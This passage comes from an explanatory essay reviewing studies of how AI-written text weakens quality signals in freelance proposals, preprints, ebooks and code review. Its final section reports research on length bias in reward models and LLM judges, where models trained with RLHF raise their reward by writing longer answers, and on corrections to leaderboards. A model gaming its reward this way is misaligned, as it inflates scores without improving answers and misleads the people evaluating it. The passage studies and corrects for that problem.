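To measure how well each proposal fitted its job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, compare the two and score the proposal 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details, avoided stock phrases and understood the goal. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring questions counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got zero for tailoring, because pasting takes no effort. In a small test, the model's marks were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' marks were to each other.

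The measure of effort is the time between a worker's first click on the job post and his application. Before ChatGPT, the average was 88 seconds and the median was 42. The measure is crude because a worker may spend that time thinking about the job or answering the phone, and about 40% of the applications from that period have no usable time.

In those years, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was $149. Clear English and the other general qualities made no measurable difference, unlike in the randomised trial of résumé corrections.

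Clients had good reason to care about tailoring. A score three points higher, about one standard deviation, was associated with a 5-percentage-point increase in the share of hired workers who finished the job with a five-star rating. The same worker also scored higher when he spent longer on a proposal. Once Galdin and Silbert accounted for effort and differences in writing speed, the score no longer predicted ratings. Clients could apparently learn little about a worker's skill from the text itself, but they could see that he had taken the time to read the post. That minute of reading plays the role that years of education play in Spence's model.

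The table compares that period with the months from late March 2024, when the site's tool had been available to workers for almost a year. The dollar values and the effect of price come from applications that clients probably looked at.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (out of 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Median time per application | 42 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Value to clients of one standard deviation more on the score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
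| Rise in five-star completions for three more points | 5 percentage points | None |
| Value to clients of one standard deviation more reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Fall in the odds of a hire for each extra $10 on the bid | 10% | 10% |

Proposals' scores varied more than before, with a standard deviation of 4.6 instead of 3.0, but the differences no longer helped clients predict who would do good work. Proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.9. Among these, the ones that took longer scored lower, possibly because workers who edited the draft cut phrases that echoed the job post. A language model might give higher scores to text by another language model, but Galdin and Silbert found the same pattern with simpler measures of word overlap.

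After ChatGPT's release, a worker's effort still predicted a five-star rating almost as well as it had before. Workers who take time over a job post are still a better choice, but clients can no longer recognise them by their proposals.

The timing suggests that AI was responsible. Before ChatGPT, three more points raised a considered applicant's chance of a job by 30–40%. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT came out, and fell to about 10% after the site introduced its tool in April 2023. But this compares the same market at different times, and other things changed too. The number of proposals per job doubled, so clients may have read each one less carefully, whether or not AI wrote it. The later ratings also come from only 1,659 hired workers.

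### Working backwards to ability

To find out what clients lose when they can't use proposals, Galdin and Silbert needed to know how able each applicant was, which nobody observes. They inferred it with a model of the market before ChatGPT. In the model, each worker has an ability a and a cost c, the lowest pay he would accept for the job. He chooses a bid b and an effort e to maximise

P(b, e) × (b − c) − e² / (2 × exp(a))

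where P is his chance of winning the job. Effort is cheaper for abler workers, and more effort produces a higher score, plus or minus some luck. The client sees the score, the bid and the worker's visible characteristics, which the model reduces to reputation, country and how soon he responded. She estimates his ability from the score and these characteristics, then hires the applicant who seems the best value, or nobody.

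Galdin and Silbert then work backwards from what people did:

1. They estimate from the records how a worker's chance of winning depends on his bid and his effort.
2. They infer his cost from his bid. Suppose that each extra dollar lowers his chance by 1% of its current value. He then does best to bid $100 above his cost, so a worker who bids $140 has a cost of $40.
3. They infer his ability from his effort. If two workers stand to gain equally from a little more effort, and one stops after 30 seconds while the other continues for two minutes, the one who continues must find it easier. The model counts him as abler.
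4. They estimate what the score told clients about ability, and use clients' choices to work out what they would pay for it.

By these estimates, clients would pay $52.16 more for a worker with one standard deviation more ability, and $97 more for a worker at the 80th percentile of ability than for one at the 20th. The 0.55 correlation between signals and ability also comes from these estimates. The visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so a client who ignored the proposals would have known very little about a worker's ability.

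"Ability" here means whatever makes a worker willing to put effort into a proposal. Galdin and Silbert infer it from the time he spends, not from his code. The five-star ratings suggest that it is related to good work, but a conscientious beginner might have plenty of it. Reputation still has value to clients, despite the 3%. The model has a separate term for how much clients value a worker's visible characteristics, and by that measure they would pay about $87 more for a worker with a high reputation than for a newcomer.

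The model's estimates also include negative costs for more than a quarter of workers, meaning that they would pay to do the job. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to the value of a good review for winning later jobs, which the model leaves out.

### A simulated market without signals

They then used the model to simulate the same market without informative proposals. Workers choose only a bid, and clients judge each worker's ability by the average for workers with the same visible characteristics. Compared with the market before ChatGPT, clients hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning bid falls by 5%, from $108.02 to $102.68.

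Able workers lose jobs partly because they tend to be more expensive. The correlation between ability and cost is only 0.19, but it hurts able workers when price matters more. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost lose 24% of their hires. Those in the bottom fifth for ability and the top fifth for cost, who offer the worst value, gain 39%, though from a low level.

Clients end up slightly better off in the simulation, by less than 1%. They hire less able workers on average but also pay them less, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Clients keep these savings because many workers compete for each job, and an able worker who can't show that he is worth more has to compete on price. Workers as a group lose 4% of their surplus, the amount by which their pay exceeds their costs, even though they no longer spend any effort on writing. The total surplus of workers and clients falls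 by only 1%, because the less able workers who replace the able ones tend to have lower costs.

These figures describe a simulation based on data from before ChatGPT, and nobody has observed such a change in who gets hired. The real market hasn't lost the signal completely, as the $14.85 in the table shows. Actual winning bids fell by about 5%, from $113 to $108, but this doesn't confirm the simulation, because the number of applicants per job also doubled. The simulation also ignores any help AI gives with the coding itself, which may matter more to clients than the proposals do.

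The simulation also leaves out adverse selection. In it, every worker who finds a job post applies, however poor their chances, so able workers never leave the site. If losing a fifth of their jobs drove some of them away, the pool of applicants would get worse, and clients might lose much more than they do in the simulation.

### A comparison group on the same site

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compares workers with and without access to Freelancer.com's AI writing tool, which the site gave only to workers on its more expensive membership plans. The study uses about 5.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Workers on plans that included the tool submitted 85% of these applications. After the tool launched, workers used it for 17% of all applications.

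To estimate the tool's effect on individual workers, Cui and colleagues compared how members with the tool and workers without it changed over the period. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model than the original ChatGPT, five weeks before the tool's launch. The researchers allowed for GPT-4 affecting the two groups differently, but assumed that its effect had settled within a month.

They measured tailoring by the word overlap between the proposal and the job post, giving rare words more weight. This is cheaper and easier to check than asking a language model, but a worker who pasted the job post into his proposal would get a perfect score.

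Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. Many members rarely used it, and Cui and colleagues estimate that using it raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations. Use also raised the chance that a client would start a private chat (a "callback") by 3.56 percentage points, about half the usual rate of 7%. They describe the callback result as significant only at the 10% level, although their standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.04. The effect faded after two months, and their estimates for hires are too imprecise to be useful.

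The gain in callbacks also came partly at non-members' expense. When a client chats with a member instead of a non-member, the measured difference between the two groups includes both the member's gain and the non-member's loss. The share of jobs that led to a chat, a hire or completed work didn't noticeably change.

Workers whose earlier proposals were more generic improved more in tailoring. Cui and colleagues write that the best writers gained 27% less than the weakest, but their table implies a larger gap, since the gain is already roughly 27% smaller for a worker just one standard deviation above the average. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because workers whose early proposals were unusually generic by chance would probably have improved a little anyway. Still, the result fits the case in the theory where AI help reduces what evaluators can learn, if good tailoring had been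 correlated with skill.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51%, and the link between tailoring and job offers by 79%. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the link between each point on their score and the chance of a job weakened by 65%. These figures overstate the loss somewhat, because scores also became more spread out. The dollar value of a standard deviation in Galdin and Silbert's score fell by 42%. Cui and colleagues' figures may understate the loss, because their data start in January 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for seven weeks and clients may already have begun to give less weight to tailored proposals.

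In both studies, tailoring lost much of its influence on clients, although the researchers measured it differently and looked at different months after the launch. Both studies cover the same site, so they are not fully independent. Cui and colleagues have better evidence on how the tool affected individual workers, but only Galdin and Silbert connect proposals to the quality of the finished work.

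Clients may still notice when a worker has put thought into an AI draft. Workers sent more than three quarters of the drafts within a minute of clicking on the tool. When the same worker spent 3.5 minutes longer on a draft, their chance of getting the job was 0.31 percentage points higher, a difference of about half the average chance for such applications. But workers may edit more when a job suits them, so the editing may not explain the difference.

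### Reviews or price

Clients who stop trusting proposals have to rely on other signals. Cui and colleagues find that a worker's position in the site's ranking, which reflects past reviews, became about 5% more predictive of a callback after the launch, but no more predictive of a job offer. Galdin and Silbert's estimates for 2024 show a larger shift, with one standard deviation of reputation worth $46 instead of $28. Some of this may come from the number of applications. They arrive within a few minutes, as Galdin told Tuck School of Business, and a client who reads from the top of the list will favour workers with good reviews without meaning to.

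Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, find the opposite for reputation on Upwork, a similar site. They followed 49,610 workers from January 2021 to March 2026 and predicted how many contracts each would win per quarter from four parts of the worker's profile: self-description, education and work history, reputation on the site, and hourly rate. They measured each part's importance by how much adding it changed the prediction, averaged over every possible order of adding the four parts.

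After ChatGPT's release, all three parts other than price became less important in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as translation, compared with unexposed occupations. The importance of reputation fell by 2.9%, and that of the three parts together by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. In the last year of the data, the combined drop was 10.1% and the rise for price was 1.8%. Siddiq and Zhang attribute this to AI making workers' output more alike, which gives clients less reason to pay for a better worker.

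Falling demand is a simpler explanation for much of the decline. The four parts add up to predicted demand, and demand in the most exposed occupations fell by about 7%. If clients need fewer translators, a profile that reads like a translator's will predict fewer contracts, even if clients care about translation skill as much as before. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the overall decline follows from falling demand, and put more weight on the growing role of price. They also find that workers with strong profiles lost more of their advantage in exposed occupations, and that demand there moved towards cheaper workers. But they had each worker's hourly rate only as of March 2026, and they saw no proposals.

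The findings from the two sites could both be right. Reviews become more useful when proposals stop being informative, and less useful if AI makes everyone's work similar. The first effect may have been stronger for coding jobs up to 2024, and the second for translation by 2026. Galdin and Silbert's data show no sign that clients became more sensitive to price, since an extra $10 on a bid reduced a worker's chances of being hired by as much in 2024 as before ChatGPT.

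### What happens to newcomers

When clients rely more on reviews, new freelancers find it harder to get started. Before ChatGPT, clients would pay about $26 more for a worker with a middling reputation than for a newcomer, and roughly the same premium for a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored. A newcomer could therefore make up for having no reviews by writing a careful proposal. By 2024, clients would pay only about $15 more for the same increase in tailoring, and they gave reputation more weight.

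A newcomer can still bid low, and the negative costs in the model suggest that many workers are willing to lose money on a job to get a review. But a job with a budget of $30 to $250 leaves little room to undercut someone who already asks for $40. Relying on reviews may be sensible for an individual client, but if every client does it, nobody finds out which newcomers are good.

Cui and colleagues raise this concern but don't measure what happened to newcomers. In Galdin and Silbert's data, clients at least kept considering newcomers' applications. Workers who had never won a job on the site sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards, and their share of the applications that clients considered rose from 8% to 15%. In the simulation, too, hiring rates change much less for workers with a given reputation than for workers of a given ability. Most of the change happens among workers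 who look the same to clients, so the newcomers who lose jobs are mainly the able ones, and less able newcomers can get those jobs instead.

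## Papers, books and reports before and after cheap AI writing

Unlike a freelancer's proposal, which only advertises his work, a paper, book or piece of code is the work itself, so AI can change its substance as well as its polish. To tell whether the substance has changed, researchers need a measure of quality that polish doesn't affect. The large studies so far use peer review, readers' ratings, and how often programmers undo a change, each of which is a proxy with its own weaknesses.

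### Scientific papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) dated January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from the archives arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law).

To find papers written with AI help, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. If a word appears five times as often in the rewrites, finding it in a new abstract is evidence that AI helped write it. An abstract is flagged once this evidence passes a threshold. The method covers only abstracts, and it almost certainly misses authors who edit AI text heavily.

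After an author's first detected use of AI, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, compared with similar authors who showed no sign of using it. Some of the increase may be an artefact, because someone who posts many papers in a month has more chances of being detected that month. The gains were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions (43–89%), which may be because AI saves the most work for people writing in a second language.

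The researchers measured how complex the writing was with the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard formula from the 1940s:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

Reversing the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score makes it a measure of complexity, so a higher number means more complex text. If an author replaces short words with longer ones until the average rises from 1.7 to 1.9 syllables per word, the complexity score rises by about 17 points even though the science is the same. A necessary technical term raises the score as much as a pompous word with the same number of syllables.

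The researchers judged the quality of preprints posted since 2023 by whether they had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers without detected AI text, the more complex ones were more likely to have been published, in all three archives, but this relationship was reversed among papers with detected AI text. The pattern was the same when the researchers measured syllables per word, certain grammatical constructions, or promotional language.

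The first of these results need not contradict Oppenheimer's experiments, in which longer words made readers think less of an author, because he changed only the words. In real papers before AI, complicated sentences and good research may have had a common cause, such as a careful team with something complicated to explain. An AI tool can produce complicated sentences without the research, which is an example of the causal version of Goodhart's law.

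The papers had at most eighteen months to get published, which is a short time, especially in the social sciences, so many of the "unpublished" ones had probably just not been published yet. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference that publishes referees' reports even for papers it rejects. Referees' scores showed the same reversal. This analysis avoids the problem of slow journals, but it covers only one field and still measures quality by referees' opinions.

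Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. In their own data, however, referees turned these papers down, which suggests that the disguise didn't work very well. Referees may also have recognised the style and disliked it, whatever they thought of the research. A third possibility is that complexity partly measures how much of the text AI wrote. If authors with weak results rely on AI more heavily, their papers will be both more complex and worse, even if the AI text fools nobody.

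The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown cause and effect, because authors chose whether to use AI. Their data also end before reasoning models arrived, so the papers they studied reflect much weaker tools than authors have now.

An editor who knows which researchers used AI can still learn something from the complexity of the writing, since it counts in favour of one group and against the other. If she doesn't know, the two relationships partly cancel out and she learns little from the writing. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions instead, which would undo some of the benefit AI brings to researchers who are good at science but bad at English.

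### Three times as many books

Amazon's customers have no referees for self-published books. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of new English-language ebooks on the site rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They drew a random sample of 331,360 books from the ten million released between 2020 and 2025, and ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of them through the AI detector Pangram.

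The share of new books with detected AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022 and passed 60% during 2025. This roughly matches the growth in releases from 100,000 to 300,000 a month. If all of that growth came from AI, AI books would make up two thirds of the total.

These results depend a good deal on which detector was used. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram was the only tool they tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% of human texts without losing accuracy. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' suspicions in reviews of technical and trade non-fiction, warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced.

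Reimers and Waldfogel define a book's quality as whatever makes people buy it. They estimate it mainly from the number of customers who have rated the book, and the average rating is secondary. In earlier sales data, the correlation between a book's sales and its number of ratings was about 0.6 seven months after publication. Since older books have had more time to collect ratings, the researchers counted the ratings twice, in February and April 2026, to see how quickly books of each age gain them. They then projected every book's total to six years after its release. For a book from late 2025, nearly all of that total is a forecast. If readers lose interest in AI books faster than in other books, the forecasts for AI books will be too high.

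By this measure, AI books from 2023 to 2025 attract 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. In the sample, they also have a lower average star rating (4.22, compared with 4.46 for human-written books) and a lower average price ($7.93, compared with $16.53).

Average quality therefore fell, but readers can still have more good books to choose from. Suppose 1,000 books come out in a month and 10% of them are decent. A few years later, 3,000 come out and 5% are decent. A reader who picks at random is half as likely to find a decent one, but there are 150 decent books instead of 100. Similarly, Reimers and Waldfogel found that the best 200 books in each category and month were no better than they would have been with fewer releases, but the books ranked below them were better. The 500th-best new romance, for example, should now have more readers than the 500th-best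 had in 2022.

### Who writes the AI books

Books containing AI text might be less popular because AI writes badly or because weaker authors use it. To separate these explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all the recent books by several thousand authors in eight narrow categories, such as world history and mysteries with female detectives. More than 40% of the books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by authors who had started earlier. Among these established authors, those whose earlier books had sold poorly were more likely to use AI.

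The study then compared books by the same author. In 2023, AI books received 89% fewer ratings than other books overall, but only 35% fewer than other books by the same author. The same-author gap was about 40% of the overall gap, and that share was similar or slightly lower in 2024 and 2025. Most of the overall gap therefore comes from differences between authors who use AI and those who don't. The rest isn't purely the effect of AI on the writing, because an author may use AI for a quick side project and write the book she cares about herself.

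If readers could see which books contained AI text, they could use this as a signal of lower quality, whether AI made the books worse or only attracted worse authors. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated text but doesn't pass this on to customers.

### How much readers gain

Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books increased consumer surplus, the value readers get from new books beyond what they pay, by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. They use a standard demand model to infer how much people like a book from its market share, then compare the surplus from each year's releases with and without the AI books. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2% to 9.8% under other assumptions about how readily readers swap one book for another.

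The model assumes readers can ignore bad books without effort, so adding a book always increases surplus, however bad the book is. In reality, readers have to look through more books to find a good one, and some buy a bad one by mistake. A mistaken purchase even raises the estimate if the buyer leaves a one-star rating, because the measure counts ratings regardless of score. The study therefore roughly estimates the benefit of variety, without subtracting the time and money readers lose in finding good books.

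The estimate has also changed a lot between versions. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel compared a world where every book was released in 2020–2022 with one where every book was released in 2023–2025. They put the gain at 21% with the actual increase in releases and 53% with a tripling. For the same two comparisons, NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by the economic research organisation that published the paper, gives about 5% and 10%. It also reports that surplus would have fallen by 13% if the number of releases had stayed the same. The 7.2% figure comes from the May 2026 revision. In the abstract of a later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel say only that the gain was modest. They have also replaced "quality" in the title with "usage", which describes their measure better.

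### Adverse selection, dilution or variety

The gains to readers may come with losses for authors. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, using daily sales records from a large publisher. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram and divided the books into three groups.

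| Share of text that the detector flagged | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The middle group probably includes some books that people wrote without AI. The detector's makers report that it wrongly flags 0.04% of human texts. If that rate applied independently to each of 200 passages in a human-written novel, the novel would have an 8% chance of at least one false flag.

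Books in the last group made up almost none of the sales in early 2023 and about 20% by mid-2026. AI books are less popular on average, but some sold very well. The most successful one sold about 80,000 copies and took in $643,000.

In the study's best-known figures, the number of books selling at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. But the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so the first quarter includes only new books, while the last also includes books up to three years old. If 100 books came out every quarter, and each earned $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one, then the 13th quarter would have 13 times as many selling books as the first and 3.4 times the revenue. Revenue per book would have fallen by 74%, even though later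 releases sold just as well as earlier ones.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also compare books released in 2023 with books released in 2025, counting only pre-orders and the first three months of sales, which avoids this problem. Revenue per book fell in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so the decline doesn't just reflect a growing number of AI books that hardly sell. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this *dilution*, meaning that more books share readers' money and attention.

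Something other than AI could also have reduced sales per book. The researchers' main argument against this is that revenue per human-written book rose by 35% in fantasy and horror, the genre that AI reached latest and least. This is suggestive, but it is only one genre, and fantasy may have become more popular for unrelated reasons. They also show that human-written books hold 88% of the top 25 places where AI books are rare and 63% where they are common. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because the number of places is fixed and human-written books would lose some even if AI books won places only in proportion to their numbers.

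There is little sign so far of the adverse selection that Akerlof described. Readers seem to avoid many of the weaker books, since AI books have fewer readers and lower prices. Authors who were publishing before ChatGPT have released more books since 2024, and according to Reimers and Waldfogel, their output of books without AI has stayed stable. The lower revenue per book that Chakrabarty and colleagues found could still eventually lead some of these authors to stop publishing, although people who write novels for pleasure may accept low earnings for years.

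Sorting appears to work less well where readers don't pay for each book. Amazon's Kindle Unlimited lets readers borrow as many books as they like for a monthly fee, so a low price no longer distinguishes one book from another. In genres with a larger share of books in the service, human-written books' lead over AI books was about 8.5 percentage points smaller. The comparison covers only eight genres, so the difference could have other causes.

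The evidence on books is therefore most consistent with a small gain in variety for readers and some dilution for authors. The effect on images may have been different. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online marketplace where AI images crowded out the production of other images. The quality and variety of the images on sale rose, whereas adverse selection would have lowered quality. Human producers can lose their market to AI even when buyers judge quality well.

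### Code that fewer people read

Programmers in a company usually submit each code change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to these reviews at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

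The average developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them. He et al. compared each developer's pull requests before and after they started using AI with those of colleagues in the same months, and attribute a 46% increase to AI at April 2026 levels of use. Two methods that were more cautious gave an average effect of only 14–18% from starting to use AI, and neither result was significant at the 5% level.

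A public target of this kind gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues found no sign of such splitting. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers' output rose when they began to use AI, not when the company announced the target. But none of these checks shows how much the additional code accomplishes, as He and colleagues point out.

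The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The table converts the shares for human review into numbers, assuming the earlier shares apply to early 2025.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
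|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more code than before, but the amount of code that no human reviewed grew ninefold. This resembles Kuhle's model of research, in which readers check a smaller share of papers as writing gets easier.

The share of pull requests that the company merged, one measure of quality, was 91% before and 85% at the end. He and colleagues describe this as essentially flat, although the share it didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. They add that the merge rate reveals little about quality once reviews have become more lenient. A careless reviewer can keep it high by approving everything.

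The other measure is the share of pull requests that are *reverts*, meaning they undo an earlier change. This is more informative because it reflects problems that appeared after the review. It stayed flat or fell slightly, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But programmers revert only the bad changes they notice, and a team that reads less of its own code may well notice fewer of them. If 4% of changes are bad enough to undo and programmers notice half of them, the revert rate is 2%. If 8% are bad and programmers notice only a quarter, the rate is still 2%.

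Programmers can also fix a fault without undoing the change that caused it. At the April 2026 level of AI use, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers can't tell whether these fixes were for old faults or new ones. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but the researchers couldn't see whether a fix was to the same file.

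This company had unlimited access to AI tools and was keen to use them, so its output probably rose more than most companies' would. But thin review is common elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects, where anyone can propose changes to the code, and found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Among these, pull requests from people with little stake in the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, whereas without AI they got more. Reviewing AI code properly may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

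### Rules that keep submissions down

Some organisations have responded to the surge in submissions by changing who may submit work, how much they may submit, or what reward they can receive. Each of these rules reduces the amount of reading but also excludes some good work.

The curl project, which maintains a free program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay people who reported security flaws. In January 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that it would stop paying at the end of the month, after a stream of poor reports, many of them apparently written with AI. People could still report flaws without payment.

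Ending a bounty discourages careless reports, but careful reporters lose more because they won it more often. Suppose the bounty is $500. A careful reporter spends $100 worth of effort and is right half the time, so he makes $150 per report on average. A careless one spends $1 on an AI-written report and is right 2% of the time, so he makes $9. Without the bounty, neither has a financial reason to report. A project could instead ask for a $20 deposit and keep it if the report is wrong. The careful reporter would still make $140, while the careless one would lose about $11. The deposit is a costly signal, like a refund guarantee. It would exclude people who can't afford it or have no easy way to pay it, and deter anyone who thinks the project might wrongly reject a valid report.

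In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main public funder of medical research, announced that from late September it would accept no more than six applications a year from any one principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project. It also said it would not consider applications that AI had substantially developed. A cap can improve quality as well as reduce quantity. Without one, a scientist loses almost nothing by adding a weak application, but under a cap that application uses up a place that a better idea could have had. The cap also excludes some good proposals from scientists who run many projects at once, and it does nothing about weak proposals from people who submit only one or two a year.

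Amazon's cap is much looser. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a September 2023 report in *The Guardian* that put the limit at three uploads per author per day, which allows 1,095 books a year. In their January version, the tenth most prolific author in their eight categories released just over 100 books in 2025, and another author released 172. The limit can stop someone from uploading thousands of books automatically, but it hardly affects even the most productive users of AI. It probably blocks almost no human-written books, except when a publisher or author uploads a large back catalogue at once.

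arXiv has instead asked for proof that someone else has already checked the work. In October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them following peer review. (A review article surveys other people's research, and a position paper argues for a point of view.) Both are easy to produce with a language model, because neither requires new experiments. The rule doesn't apply to ordinary research papers.

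This shifts much of the reading from arXiv's volunteer moderators to journals and conferences, which are also short of referees. The rule also shuts out good work that hasn't yet found a publisher. A well-connected professor can wait a year for a journal's decision because colleagues will read her draft anyway, but a free public archive may be an unknown researcher's only way to reach readers before the argument is out of date.

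## Tests of reward models and AI judges

Companies that train language models need to evaluate far more answers than people could read, so they leave most of the judging to reward models and LLM judges. These evaluators are easier to test than people, because a researcher can give them thousands of answers and change a single feature at a time. The feature researchers have studied most is length, which is easy to measure and easy for a model to increase.

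### From human comparisons to longer answers

Length bias can build up over the steps of RLHF. People choose the longer of two answers slightly more often, because it contains more or because it looks more thorough. Length is much easier to detect in a text than correctness, so a reward model trained on their choices may rely on length more than they did. The language model can then raise its scores just by writing more.

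Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced these steps with small language models and three sets of comparisons. In each set, the preferred answer was longer slightly more than half the time. The table shows the results, with lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human raters | Upvotes on a question site | A model prompted to write better and worse answers |
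| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the original model after RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length and compared rewards within each group before and after training. For web questions, only 2% of the reward gain remained, though this figure is based on the few answers whose lengths overlapped. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept answers shorter, but the share that remained was still only 15%.

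They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length for web questions was 156 tokens, so a 156-token answer scored 1 and a 78-token answer scored 0.5, regardless of content. Training on this formula raised the win rate about as much as training on the reward model did.

The win rates come from LLM judges simulating human raters, and these judges may have shared the reward model's bias toward length. That bias can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, their picks won only 48% of comparisons on web questions, despite being longer on average (141 tokens) than the answers from length-only training (118). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen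 its answers with more descriptive text.

It was difficult to remove the length bias without making the reward model less accurate. When the researchers balanced the web comparisons by length, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the model's accuracy in predicting the raters' choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%. Apparently, much of what the model had learned about people's preferences was their preference for length.

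### Choosing the best of 16

A developer can also use a reward model without further training by having the language model write 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is the answer's quality plus a term for its length, and the two are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1.

The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 16 random draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 points above average. Quality and length contribute equally to the score, so the chosen answer is on average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in each. Choosing on quality alone would have raised quality by 1.77 standard deviations. A developer who could see quality would need only six answers to choose from to match the 1.25 gain.

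More generally, if length has a weight of b in the score, the expected gains are

quality: 1.77 / √(1 + b²)

length: 1.77 × b / √(1 + b²)

At b = 0.5, quality rises by 1.58 and length by 0.79. At b = 0.1, the loss of quality is less than 1%, so a mild length bias does little harm to this kind of selection.

A reward model's preference for length is more worrying in training than in selection. Selection can only choose among the 16 answers, but training can produce answers longer than any the original model would have written. It is easier for a model to add a paragraph than to be right more often, so even a small weight on length can have a large effect if training continues long enough, which is the extremal kind of Goodhart failure.

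### Corrections to public rankings

AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test, had an LLM judge compare each model's answers with those of a baseline model, and a model could raise its ranking by writing longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for this. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, the method fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. It then sets that difference to zero and calculates how often the model would have won.

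*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that this change raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between answers from two models, from 0.94 to 0.98. Proprietary models generally rose in the ranking, as one would expect if the developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's length bias.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena respond to style too. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) published a correction for the site's own ranking, in a post by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The ranking normally gives each model a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths, using the same formula as a reward model. The correction adds terms for headings, bold text, lists and length. It measures the difference in length as

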